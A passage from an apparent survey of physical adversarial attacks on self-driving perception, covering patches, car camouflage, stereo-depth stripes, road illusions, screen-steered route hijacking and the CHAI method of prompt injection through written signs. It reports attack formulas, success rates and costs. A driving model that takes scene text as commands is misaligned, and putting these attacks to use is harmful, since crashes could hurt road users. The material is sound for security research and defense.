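Here g summarizes the whole photograph and f describes its parts. The corresponding quantities for the drawing are g* and f*, and η is the weight of the second sum. The software compresses f to its ten strongest components before the comparison, to focus the search on features that different encoders are likely to share.

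To measure success, Guo and colleagues asked the target model for the object most likely to influence the car's next driving decision. The attack succeeded if GPT-4o rated the answer close enough to a description of a stop sign. The times are for two A100 data-centre graphics processors. The last column divides each time by the success rate on GPT-4o to give the average computing time per success.

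| Method | Seconds per photograph | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude Sonnet 4 | Minutes per success on GPT-4o (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 79 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 77 |
| M-Attack | 101 | 29.4% | 10.0% | 5.7 |
| DAPatch | 123 | 1.9% | 0.6% | 108 |
| IAP | 148 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 164 |
| PhysPatch | 152 | 40.3% | 14.5% | 6.3 |
| FOA-Attack | 174 | 34.3% | 13.4% | 8.5 |
| SIA | 806 | 5.5% | 1.1% | 244 |
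| MuMoDig | 924 | 5.8% | 1.2% | 266 |
| SSA-CWA | 1,650 | 3.0% | 0.8% | 917 |

More computing time did not bring more success. The slowest method took almost eleven times as long as PhysPatch and succeeded on 3% of the photographs. M-Attack, an earlier and simpler method, needed slightly less computing time per success than PhysPatch. PhysPatch is the better choice for an attacker who can use only one place, because its higher chance of success there matters more than the 51 seconds M-Attack saves. An attacker who could choose among many places would get about the same number of successes from either method for the same computing time.

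The patch's elaborate shape adds little to the attack's success. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with a fixed square, the success rate on GPT-4o fell only from 40.3% to 37.9%. Size had a larger effect. Enlarging the patch from 90 to 150 pixels a side raised the rate from 33% to 42% on a sample of 100 photographs. The attack also affected driving decisions. When asked what the car should do next, the models chose an action because of the nonexistent stop sign in 10.3% to 38.5% of cases, depending on the model. The rate for GPT-4o was 37.4%.

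The 152 seconds exclude the time for drawing the wanted scene and about three seconds for finding the patch's centre, a step that all nine methods in the comparison share. More importantly, that is the time to make a pattern for only one photograph. The patch starts as a copy of the pixels it covers, and in the main test no colour value could change by more than 16 levels out of 255. Each pattern is therefore a slightly altered picture of one surface in one light, and it would still have that surface's colours on another wall.

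In a small test by Guo and colleagues, patches succeeded less often once printed. They photographed ten street scenes, added random transformations and penalties for unprintable colours to the search for patches, printed the patches on a desktop printer and photographed the scenes again with a phone. The test did not involve a vehicle. On GPT-4o, the digital patches succeeded in five of the ten scenes and the printed ones in two. Across four models, successes fell from 15 out of 40 to 8 out of 40. The sample is small, but a loss of nearly half suggests that an attacker should expect to need more than one round. They do not report how long printing, mounting or photographing took.

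### One pattern for many scenes

An attacker can also compute a single pattern on many scenes at once and use it wherever it fits. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) does this for end-to-end systems that choose from a fixed list of possible paths, in one case 16,384 of them. A neural network scores every path, and the system takes the highest-scoring one. The attack tries to give an unsafe path the highest score. Its loss function rewards driving ahead regardless of other traffic, drifting towards the edge of the road, and braking abruptly.

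Bouzidi and colleagues trained one such patch in 10 to 15 minutes on a single RTX 3060, a graphics card for home computers. Their software pasted the patch onto vehicles in recorded driving scenes, rotated and scaled it at random, and optimized it for all the scenes at once. PhysPatch, by Guo and colleagues, takes 152 seconds per photograph, so six photographs take about 15 minutes and all 992 in its main test would take almost 42 hours. The comparison is rough because Bouzidi and colleagues used a slower processor and had their target models' weights, while Guo and colleagues attacked models they couldn't inspect.

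The short training time also does not show whether the patch would work on a road, because the patch existed only in simulation. The study's collision rates of 25.8% to 50.7% come from a different version of the attack, which alters the camera image directly and computes a new change for every image.

A patch can be reused across models as well as scenes. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) computed one patch for each of three driving models in the simulator CARLA, and a fourth for all three together. Patches made for one model kept much of their effect on the others, with transfer rates of 0.73 to 0.91. The shared patch saves work in production and placement, because the attacker needs only one print and doesn't have to know which of the three models a passing car uses. It doesn't necessarily save computing, since the search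 has to score every candidate on all three models.

### How access sets the computing time

Without the weights, the attacker pays for every look at the target's output. The computing time is then roughly

C = N · t / k

for N queries that take t each, with k of them running at the same time. The search by Fernandez and colleagues took 6,000 queries for one patch, or 30,000 if each randomly transformed version counts separately. Zimmer and colleagues needed an average of 123 for a much easier task. With one query at a time, this gives the following durations.

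| Queries | At one second each | At one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | 2 minutes | 2 hours |
| 6,000 | 100 minutes | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 500 hours |

One second per query is a cautious assumption for a model on the attacker's own computer, which can also process many candidates at once. One minute is optimistic for an attacker who must print each candidate and hold it in front of a car's camera, and with a single car k is 1. The attack takes sixty times as long in the second column, with the same algorithm and number of queries. The second column also assumes that the attacker can read the model's scores, which a car in service normally doesn't display.

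The number of queries also depends on conditions at the scene. In digital tests of a hiding attack on the detector Faster R-CNN, Zimmer and colleagues needed an average of about 5 queries at 10 lux (near darkness) and about 596 at 5,000 lux. At one minute per query, that would take about five minutes at 10 lux and ten hours at 5,000 lux.

Transferring a pattern from a surrogate is faster because the attack never queries the target while it computes. PhysPatch completes 300 steps this way in 152 seconds, about half a second per step. The success rate is lower, however, at 40%, and the attacker has to test a pattern to find out whether it works.

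### Computing and choosing patterns during the drive

An attacker who wants to change the pattern while the target is moving has to finish each computation before the view changes. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this against adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle ahead. They attacked OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai that owners can add to more than 250 car models. Its neural network processes 20 camera images a second and estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The attack makes the estimate too large, so the car accelerates towards the vehicle ahead.

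A new image arrives every 50 milliseconds, which is too soon to compute a good patch from nothing. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the patch from the previous image, shift and resize it to follow the vehicle ahead, and improve it a little further. They change pixels only inside the box around that vehicle, and only those with the most influence on the distance. In simplified form, the software minimizes

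−∇g(d) + λ‖Δ‖

where g(d) is a smooth curve fitted to the predicted distances, ∇g(d) is its slope, Δ is the change to the pixels and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. Because the formula uses the slope, the predicted distance drifts gradually. A sudden jump would be easier for a monitoring system to detect.

The attack starts only when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and the headway time, which is the distance between them divided by the car's own speed, has fallen below a safety limit of two or three seconds. At 60 miles per hour, this is a gap of about 54 to 80 metres. Zhou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated drives for each method, at first without emergency braking or a driver who could intervene. Their attack caused a collision in every drive. A standard gradient method with the same timing, limited to five steps per image, caused collisions in 53.4% of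 drives. When their own attack started at random times instead, it caused collisions in 3.5%.

The success rates fell when the simulation included the software's limits on acceleration and a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. The attack then succeeded in 82.6% of the drives if emergency braking was switched off or relied on the manipulated camera, and in 48.7% if it had a separate camera.

Zhou and colleagues also used a real car, a Lexus with OpenPilot installed. On the road, the patch increased the estimated distance by 15.3 metres on average, but the altered images went to a second copy of the network that did not control the car. In a separate test, the manipulated system controlled the car, which drove into a dummy vehicle built from plastic pipe with a picture of a car's rear attached. Without the attack, the car followed the dummy at a safe distance. The emergency braking system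 issued a warning only 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision.

The computation fits within the 50-millisecond limit, although the published figures are hard to reconcile. Finding the vehicle ahead took 10.1 milliseconds on the device in the car, but Zhou and colleagues report a total overhead of 1.52 milliseconds, which cannot include that step. Even the sum of the two, 11.62 milliseconds, is well under the limit.

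This speed depends on breaking into the vehicle's system to read and change the camera images, which malware on the OpenPilot device did in the experiments. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attacker could instead show the patch on a screen at the back of the vehicle ahead, or project it there. They did not test either option, and in their threat model this attacker still reads data from the target's network. A screen would add a delay, and the pattern would have to work despite changes in light and viewing angle.

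The preparation takes far longer than 50 milliseconds. The attacker has to study the source code, or buy or rent a car with the same software and examine it, and then find a way into the target. Malware that works on one car may work on others with the same software, so the same preparation could be used to attack many cars.

An attack that starts over with each image would be too slow even with this access. The digital version of Bouzidi and colleagues' attack takes one to two seconds per image, and at OpenPilot's rate another 20 to 40 images would arrive in that time.

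Choosing among finished patterns is much easier than computing new ones. The infrared display built by Kühr and colleagues can change its pattern or switch off by remote control, so an attacker can compute the patterns beforehand and choose one on the spot. When the lights were off and the display was still rotating, the classifiers recognized nearly all the signs correctly. An attacker could therefore wait for a particular vehicle and leave other traffic undisturbed. The prototype can show only full circles and circular sectors.

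### Equipment and labour

Few studies give prices. All three amounts in the table come from Zimmer and colleagues, who cite the two larger ones to show how cheap their own method is.

| Equipment | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from a desktop printer | none given | Guo and colleagues, 2025 |
| Infrared torch with a printed film | under US$50 | Zimmer and colleagues, 2025 preprint |
| Rotating infrared display | "low-cost commodity hardware" | Kühr and colleagues, 2026 |
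| Infrared lasers in earlier studies | thousands of US dollars | Zimmer and colleagues, 2025 preprint |
| Infrared projector | tens of thousands of US dollars | Zimmer and colleagues, 2025 preprint |

The projector is the most expensive item and gives the finest control, because it can set individual pixels. Zimmer and colleagues get part of that control from the printed film, which blocks the light in small squares. Their price covers the equipment but not the measurements and computing that come first.

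Computing costs little in any of these attacks. Making a PhysPatch pattern takes two processors 152 seconds, or 0.084 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $10 per processor-hour, this costs 84 cents, and the slowest of the nine methods would cost about $9. Buying a test vehicle would cost far more, and even renting one for a few days could cost more than the torch and the processor time combined.

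Expert labour may be the largest cost, but the published comparisons cover processor time and equipment, not hours of work. Kühr and colleagues assume basic knowledge of electrical engineering, and Zhou and colleagues assume a thorough understanding of the target's software, but neither assumption can be converted into days or wages.

Because of this gap, it is also unclear how much AI coding agents, programs that write and run code with little supervision, would shorten the work. None of the studies discussed here measured this for attacks on vehicles. An agent could plausibly help adapt published code, train a surrogate or set up a simulation, which would reduce M and the programming that precedes C. Published code already saves some of this work. Guo and colleagues used the official code for the eight competing methods, and Zhou and colleagues have released their simulation platform. An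 agent would reduce P and O less, because someone still has to mount the print, wait for the right light and observe how a camera responds.

Computing may account for little of the time needed to make a working pattern. Suppose that printing and mounting take one hour, an outdoor test takes another, and the attacker needs five rounds. With PhysPatch, which computes for 152 seconds per round, the five rounds take about 10.2 hours, of which computing accounts for 2%. With the slowest method in the comparison, they take 12.3 hours. Computing almost eleven times faster therefore shortens the work by only 17%, not counting time spent on the model and the images. If each computation instead needed 100 hours of queries to a physical car, computing would account for 98% of the time.

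A short computing time therefore does not necessarily mean a short crafting time. Security engineers who rate an attack by elapsed time need the whole sum, but the literature mostly reports the computing time, C. The sum applies only to the first working pattern. If that pattern works in other places and on other cars, the next attacker only needs to print a copy and put it up.

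## Printed patterns, screens and written words in the scene

After making a pattern, an attacker has to choose where to display it. A sticker on a sign is in view for a few seconds and can change only how the car reads that sign. A screen on the back of a moving vehicle can stay in view for a whole journey and show a different pattern at every junction. Researchers have also put patterns on clothing, car bodywork and the road surface, and have used ordinary written words against models that process language.

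### Signs and traffic lights

The best-known attack on a traffic sign dates from 2017 and used black-and-white stickers. According to *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Eykholt and colleagues modelled how a sign's appearance varies in the physical world, computed a pattern that caused errors across those variations, and stuck printed copies on signs. The stickers made a classifier mislabel the signs, which it did not first have to find in a full scene.

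A sticker over the word or number on a sign is effective, but drivers look there too, and the sticker may have to stay up for a long time before the target car passes. Ji and colleagues therefore confine the pattern to the sign's rim. Segmentation software traces the sign's outline, and a neural network generates a pattern for the strip along it. The loss function penalizes patterns that differ from the rest of the sign in colour, texture and fine detail. In tests on four sign classifiers, the highest success rate was 90%, counted per image, and printed copies also worked from several distances and angles. These classifiers are research models, but other researchers have tested the sign recognition in cars on sale.

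Digital tests can make sign patches look more dangerous than they are. Simple tests paste the pattern onto an image with little regard for the sign's angle or lighting. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures how much this matters, using more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs. It includes data on each sign's position and lighting, so that software can tilt, scale and shade a patch to match. Under these conditions, patch attacks appeared to be a smaller threat than earlier work had suggested. Success in simpler simulations also failed to predict success with realistic rendering. Taking a fixed percentage off the older figures would therefore not correct them, because the patches that do best in a simple test may not be the ones that do best in a realistic one.

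*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) tested patches against traffic-light detection on an automated Audi Q5 while it drove itself around a closed site in Karlsruhe. The car's software combined the detections with earlier frames, positions and map data before deciding the state of the light, which makes it harder to attack than a detector working on single images. But the car was only 1 to 7 metres from the traffic light. In the set-up used by Wang and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, so it would have to recognize a red light well before it came this close.

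### Patterns on clothing

A hiding attack that uses a patch worn by a pedestrian is clearly dangerous, but its measured success depends on how a study counts missed detections. Most studies compare the detector's box with the true box by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and a patch makes the detector draw a box around only the top 80 pixels of the person. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 20,000, so the IoU is 0.4. With the usual threshold of 0.5, this counts as a missed pedestrian, although a car would presumably still brake for the smaller box.

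Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, instead propose counting a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true box. Under their rule, an attack on an image succeeds if it hides at least one person.

The first part of the new measure is stricter than the usual measure, but the second part can be more lenient because the software puts a patch on every person in the image. If each of five people has an independent 20% chance of disappearing, the chance that at least one disappears is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In one test on driving images, the success rate was 68.1% under the new measure and 64.2% under the usual one. The new measure better distinguishes a missed pedestrian from a badly drawn box, but it doesn't always give a lower success rate, and it doesn't measure the risk to a single pedestrian.

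The new rule also requires a different loss. Earlier attacks mostly reduced the detector's confidence, and a less accurate box with moderate confidence could then take the place of the original. When Cao and colleagues tried to reduce only the IoU, the box moved a little but the detector still found the person. Their loss is a product:

L = max (o · s · IoU)

where o is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, s is its confidence that the object is a person, and the maximum is over the ten boxes with the highest confidence. The loss falls only if every box that fits the person well loses confidence or moves away.

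Each patch was computed on one surrogate detector, using photographs in which people appear fairly large. Pedestrians take up less of a driving image, so the software added empty borders to some training photographs to make the people relatively smaller. A patch computed on YOLO v2 had a success rate of 71.3% on that model and between 31.2% and 55.5% on seven others. An earlier method scored 67.2% on YOLO v2 and between 23.2% and 51.0% on the others. The newer patch transferred better, but its success still depended heavily on the detector.

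In the physical test, a person stood still less than four metres from the camera with an A4 printed patch on their chest. The detector YOLOv4-tiny, a small model designed for speed, missed the person for more than two seconds. That is long enough for a tracker that drops an object after a few missed frames to lose the person. But a car at 30 miles per hour covers four metres in 0.3 seconds. To prevent braking, the patch would have to work from at least 15 metres, where it appears about a quarter as wide as it does at four.

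A pattern on clothing is harder to use when the wearer moves, because the clothing folds and the pattern turns away from the camera. Designers of adversarial T-shirts handle the folds by bending the pattern at random during the computation. An earlier attack on Transfuser, a research driving agent, succeeded in CARLA with a pedestrian who stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car. According to *Dynamic Deception* (2026), this made the patch unrealistically large in the image. In that paper's experiments, one person standing at the roadside did not disturb the agent enough to make the whole system fail, so its proposed attack uses several pedestrians who move and act together.

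### Camouflage for a whole car

Many driving systems now merge the images from cameras all around the car into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, rather than looking for objects in each image separately. The grid is an overhead map in which each cell holds the network's internal description of one piece of ground. Other parts of the system use it to find vehicles or mark out the road. A small patch on a parked car has little effect on these systems because it is visible from only some angles.

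Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, cover the whole car instead. They generate pairs of simulated scenes that are identical except that one contains the car and the other doesn't. The software feeds both through the network and compares the grids:

L = mean of |B(with car) − B(without car)| near the car

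B is the content of the grid. As the loss falls, the grid shows less of the car. A second term in the full loss keeps the colours from changing abruptly between neighbouring points.

The attack needs the restriction to the area near the car, because the car fills only about 3% of the grid and irrelevant changes elsewhere would otherwise overwhelm the search. Lyu and colleagues measured the effect by average precision, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1. The BEVFormer-base model scored 0.618 for the normally painted car, 0.612 for a camouflage computed on the whole grid, and 0.191 for one computed with the restriction. Attacking the final detection scores, as most earlier methods do, lowered average precision only to 0.564.

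For the physical test, the researchers printed the camouflage, stuck it to a full-size Audi and photographed the car with a six-camera rig from different distances and directions. The success rate is the share of cases in which a model detected the normally painted car but not the camouflaged one. CNCA, in the table, is an earlier camouflage that the same group designed for detectors that work on single images.

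| Research model | CNCA | Camouflage computed on the BEV grid |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (white-box) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The camouflage averaged 51.2% on the three models that were not used to compute it, slightly more than on the one that was. Transfer at this level is unusual, and it supports the idea that different networks represent a car in similar ways once they have built such a grid. However, BEVFormer-small is closely related to the white-box model, and the high average depends mainly on BEVDet-R50. The comparison with CNCA also gives the new method an advantage, because Lyu and colleagues applied the older texture to the Audi without optimizing it for that car or for these models.

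Lyu and colleagues used an IoU threshold of 0.5, so the success rate near 50% may include cases where the model detected the car but misplaced its box. Some of their examples show the car disappearing altogether and others show inaccurate boxes. Cao and colleagues had identified the same problem for pedestrians. Lyu and colleagues tested research models on recorded images, and no vehicle drove towards the camouflaged Audi. LiDAR would still register the car's body.

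Computing the texture took about 20 hours on one data-centre processor, compared with 152 seconds on two for a PhysPatch pattern. One texture works from many viewpoints and in many scenes, but it fits only the body shape it was computed for, so an attacker has to repeat the computation to hide a different type of vehicle. The attacker also has to cover an entire car, which takes far more work than putting up a poster.

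### Stripes and pictures that distort distance

Some cars and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same place. The shift between the images, called the disparity, gives the distance:

Z = f · B / d

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the disparity in pixels. To find d, the software looks for the part of the right image that best matches a given point in the left one. On an ordinary surface there is usually one good match. On evenly spaced stripes there are several, because shifting the pattern by one stripe spacing makes it look the same again. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

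C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n · s)

where C is the cost of a match at point x, s the spacing of the pattern in the image and n any whole number.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, cameras 0.3 metres apart and a surface 10 metres away, the true disparity is 30 pixels. If the pattern repeats every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 pixels fit about equally well, so the software can place the surface at 15 metres or 7.5 metres instead. As the car approaches, the disparity and the pattern's spacing in the image grow in the same proportion, so a mismatch of a given number of repeats produces the same percentage error at every distance. A computed patch, by contrast, often stops working when its size in the image changes.

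A small striped patch can still fail to mislead a model about its distance. In an example from *DepthVanish*, a model estimated that a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7.1 metres away when the true distance was 7. The repetition created too little ambiguity within the patch, so the paper's attack adds optimized intervals between the repeated parts. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also uses a structured patch, with repeated blocks, many gaps and sharp edges, and compares it with one whose individual pixels a computer has optimized. The tests used a small unmanned ground vehicle with its cameras at the height of those on an SUV. It approached both patches from 10 metres and stopped at 2, recording about 144 pairs of images. The researchers had no LiDAR to measure the true distance, so they estimated it from the images, which adds some uncertainty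 to the measured errors.

In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reported that a team led by Sara Rampazzi, with two universities in Japan, had tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks and found the same weakness in all of them. In one driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the autonomous vehicle behind it placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, an error large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Even a small pattern could cause this kind of error if it was in the right place.

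The University of Florida gives no success rates or distances, and the team will not present the study until November 2026, at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. For now it is hard to tell how often a car would brake, or how the result for small patterns fits with the failed patch in *DepthVanish*. The university does mention real vehicles and a controlled test site, which most of the stereo work lacks. Rampazzi also points out that ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker, so a manufacturer would have a reason to fix the error even if no one attacked a car this way.

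Stripes disturb the distance estimate directly, but an attacker can also compute a texture to produce a specific result. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers an object with a texture that makes a stereo model blend it into the background, so the distance estimates no longer separate the two. The researchers tested the textures in simulation and on real stereo images. In a full driving system, the errors led to missed obstacles and faulty paths.

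A flat picture can have the opposite effect and make an object appear where there is none. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, use anamorphic art, the technique behind street paintings that look three-dimensional from one spot. They stretch a picture of a vehicle across the road so that it looks upright to an approaching camera. By similar triangles, the length of the picture on the ground is

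L = d · h / (H − h)

where d is the distance from the camera to the near edge, H the height of the camera and h the apparent height of the object. The formula also shows a limit. If the object is to look two thirds as high as the camera, the picture must be twice as long as the viewing distance. As the apparent height approaches that of the camera, the necessary length grows without limit.

Shuvo and Hossain computed their pictures with YOLO v2 as the surrogate and tested them in CARLA on four other detectors. The attack began to work about 10 metres from the picture, and in good conditions its success rate reached more than 90% of frames. Rain and darkness reduced the effect. At 30 to 40 miles per hour, a car that reacts 8 metres from the picture has 0.4 to 0.6 seconds before reaching it. The car can't stop in time, but there is nothing to hit. The danger is that it brakes hard in front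 of other traffic. All the tests were run in simulation on camera-based detectors. LiDAR would measure a flat road, and so should a stereo camera, unless the picture also disrupted the matching between its two images.

### Steering a car from the vehicle ahead

Patterns on the road surface can also change a car's course. In the "dirty road" attack of 2021, Sato and colleagues used markings that looked like ordinary dirt to make a lane-centring system steer to one side. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this attack and most others aim to cause a brief failure, such as a crash or lane departure. Their system, JackZebra, is designed to lead a car to a different destination while the car keeps driving normally.

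An attacker's vehicle drives ahead of the victim with a screen on its back. Before the attack, software computes a set of patches to show on the screen, each of which makes the victim's driving model steer in a particular direction. During the drive, the software chooses which patch to show based on how the victim's car responds. If the car should turn left at a junction, the screen might show a patch that makes it go straight, then one that makes it turn slightly right if it begins to drift left.

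To make each patch robust, Sun and colleagues go a step further than averaging over random conditions. A second search looks for changes in the background and in the navigation data that weaken the patch, and the patch has to work in spite of them:

min over δ of max over c of L(δ, c)

where δ is the patch and c stands for the changes in its surroundings. The two searches take turns. If the second one finds a difficult combination of light and background, the next steps improve the patch for it. This makes the patch more reliable, but it doesn't guarantee success in conditions outside the limits of the search.

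Feedback matters because even a good patch produces small errors. A car heading two degrees away from the intended direction is about 1.7 metres off course after 50 metres, roughly half the width of a lane. The driving model also keeps planning towards its own destination, which counteracts the attack at every step. The attacker cannot calculate all this in advance, so a camera on the back of the lead vehicle tracks the victim's movement, and the software can correct a deviation before it grows.

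Sun and colleagues tested JackZebra in CARLA on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and TCP, an older and smaller driving network without a language model. They drew up three alternatives to each of 13 ordinary routes, with one, two or three junctions. An attack succeeded if the victim arrived within a few metres of the attacker's chosen destination within the time limit.

| Junctions on the route | SimLingo | TCP |
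|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

When the screen switched to a new patch, the victim's steering changed in the intended direction only about three times in four. But the car reached the attacker's destination on 87% of the routes, which suggests that later corrections made up for many of the wrong responses. The success rate fell as routes became longer. Over three junctions, the attack succeeded ten times out of thirteen, which is equivalent to about 92% per junction if each is independent. At that rate, an attack over ten junctions would succeed about 42% of the time. Some failures occurred because the simulation software crashed, and others because a traffic light separated the two vehicles or the road was too narrow.

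The lead vehicle obeys traffic lights and switches its screen off when it stops, so the victim also stops normally. A screen can be turned off when it isn't needed, as can the laser that activates some patches, but a poster stays visible to everyone. The victim ran no red lights, but at two of five stop signs it stopped with the lead vehicle and didn't stop again after that vehicle moved off. The attack lost control of the victim in three of 14 combinations of weather and light. Two of the three had heavy rain, and in the other, low sun reflected off the screen.

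In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues compared the hijacked car with a car instructed to drive the attacker's route, but not with one following the same lead vehicle with its screen blank. Driving models learn from traffic in which following the car ahead is often right, so some of the effect could come from a tendency to follow. A comparison with a fixed patch would show how much the feedback contributes.

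In most of the tests, the attacker also had the victim model's weights. Sun and colleagues tested whether patches transfer between models by computing them on one version of TCP and using them against two others, one of which had been trained further. On four routes, the victim completed 79% to 100% of the attacker's route. The versions differ in some layers but share a basic design, so the result is more relevant to a software update than to an unknown model from another manufacturer.

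The physical test took place indoors with two small model cars. One carried a phone as its screen, and the other sent its camera images to a server running TCP. Without a patch, the second car drove almost straight. In one room, a patch for turning left changed its average steering angle to 20.5 degrees left, and a patch for turning right changed it to 13.1 degrees right. This shows that a screen can steer a model car. However, the patches appeared in a preset order and the car had no route of its own to follow, so the results on feedback and route hijacking come only from simulation.

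An attack on a vehicle in service would face further obstacles. Even if a patch controlled the steering, software that compared the car's position with its planned route would detect a wrong turn. Sun and colleagues recommend checking camera data against maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors over longer stretches of road.

### Driving models that use language

If a model describes the road in words, an attacker can target that description too. Fernandez and colleagues compared three such models, which connect images to language in different ways. Dolphins uses cross-attention, in which the language model repeatedly draws on the image features as it generates its answer. OmniDrive-L uses a small network to convert the image features into input for the language model. LeapVAD first lists critical objects, such as pedestrians, and then selects an action through either a quick routine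 or slower reasoning.

The tests took place in CARLA. In the first scenario, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour, and a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the second, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right on a motorway, towards a concrete barrier. Fernandez and colleagues took a frame every half second and counted the share in which the model recommended the unsafe action. The last column gives the share of frames at the crossing in which the model's description mentioned a pedestrian.

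| Model | Unsafe advice at the crossing | Unsafe advice on the motorway | Unsafe advice without a patch | Pedestrian mentioned, without and with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 3.8% | 92.3% and 21.2% |
| OmniDrive-L | 71.8% | 75.6% | 5.1% | 89.7% and 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 6.3% | 94.6% and 48.2% |

The failures lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive sampled frames, or about three seconds, so a rule requiring several frames to agree would not have helped much.

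LeapVAD's output mentioned a pedestrian in 48.2% of frames but recommended accelerating in 68.4%. These shares add up to 116.6%, so at least 16.6% of frames must have had both. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a model can detect a danger and still choose the wrong action. This may be true, but the overlap is weak evidence for it, because they identified mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing". That search would also have counted an answer stating that there was no pedestrian at the crossing.

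The comparison does not establish which design is safest. OmniDrive-L was the least vulnerable by the averages in the table. But when Fernandez and colleagues broke the results down by distance, they found it the most vulnerable between 10 and 25 metres, with success rates of 82% to 91% at the crossing, and LeapVAD the most robust. Both findings could be correct if the attack on OmniDrive-L failed more often at other distances, but they say its design makes it vulnerable regardless of how large the patch appears. They also describe querying only Dolphins during the search for patches. If they used those patches on all three models, the figures for the other two measure how well the attack transfers and are not directly comparable with the figure for Dolphins.

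An attacker may not need a patch at all, because these models can read. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the answer y of a vision-language model as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

The vision encoder f_v turns the camera image I into a list of vectors, and f_t does the same for the written prompt p, which contains the operator's instructions. The language model f_l then processes both together. If the image contains a sign with the word "Proceed", the meaning of that word enters the same calculation as the instructions. Nothing in the formula marks the instructions as commands and the sign as part of the scenery. The model learned in training to follow written instructions, so it may treat the sign as one. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

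A driving model can't ignore all writing, because it has to obey stop signs and road closure notices. It has to determine which words apply to it and whether they make sense in the situation. In two examples from Burbano and colleagues, the driving model DriveLM did this correctly. It decided to stop while people were crossing the road, although someone held up a sign telling it to go on. A third sign had the same wording as one of the first two but different colours, and the model decided to proceed.

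CHAI, short for command hijacking against embodied AI, searches for signs that work more reliably. It first uses another language model to build a dictionary of possible wordings. It then tests wordings in different colours, fonts, sizes and positions, and keeps the combinations that most often produce the answer the attacker wants. As in expectation over transformation, it evaluates each candidate on several images of a scene, because the attacker doesn't know exactly which image the vehicle will take. SceneTAP, an earlier method, produces a separate text for each image and can't improve it if the first attempt fails.

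The highest success rate on DriveLM was 81.8%, judged by the model's answers. Burbano and colleagues also attacked two drone systems, reaching 95.5% on CloudTrack, which identifies objects from the air, and 72.8% on a system that chooses emergency landing sites. These are best results on different tasks, so they don't show which underlying model is more resistant. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish, so a defense that looks only for English commands would miss some of the signs.

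The attacker does not need the model's weights, but Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the target model beforehand and knows its task and the operator's prompt. The prompt might appear in the manufacturer's documentation or leak. An attacker without it could guess at a wording, but would have to test it on the road.

Burbano and colleagues also tested CHAI on a small robotic vehicle and reported success rates that reached at least 87% under different lighting and viewing conditions. Unlike the simulated tests, this one used a real camera and a physical sign. However, the vehicle relied on a vision-language model for its decisions, and most cars in service do not. In Waymo's system, a misleading sign would have to change the vision-language model's interpretation of the scene, and the error would have to remain after the system combined that interpretation with other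 sensor data and then pass a separate check on the path before the car acted on it.

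## Light and other signals aimed at the sensors

An attacker can switch a light on for one vehicle and then off, leaving nothing on the sign, whereas a printed pattern affects every car that passes and stays behind as evidence. Some light is also invisible to people, so a driver can see an ordinary stop sign while the camera records a pattern. However, the attacker needs a powered device with a clear line of sight to the target, and its light must be bright enough for the sensor to detect in sunlight.

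An attacker can shine light onto an object, such as a road sign, or directly into the sensor. A sign doesn't move, so the attacker can aim the projection in advance. A sensor on a moving car is much harder to hit, but light that enters it can disturb the whole image.

### Visible projections

*SLAP* (2021), by Lovisotto and colleagues, used a video projector to put a pattern on a sign, instead of a sticker. The main weakness of a visible projection is that people can see it. The method also needs a model of how projected colours will look on a particular sign, and Zimmer and colleagues found that such a model was available only for stop signs. They compared their own infrared method with *SLAP* on 100 images of stop signs at 120 lux, which is fairly dim. The infrared method caused an error on every image after an average of 2.4 queries, which they consider comparable to *SLAP*'s result.

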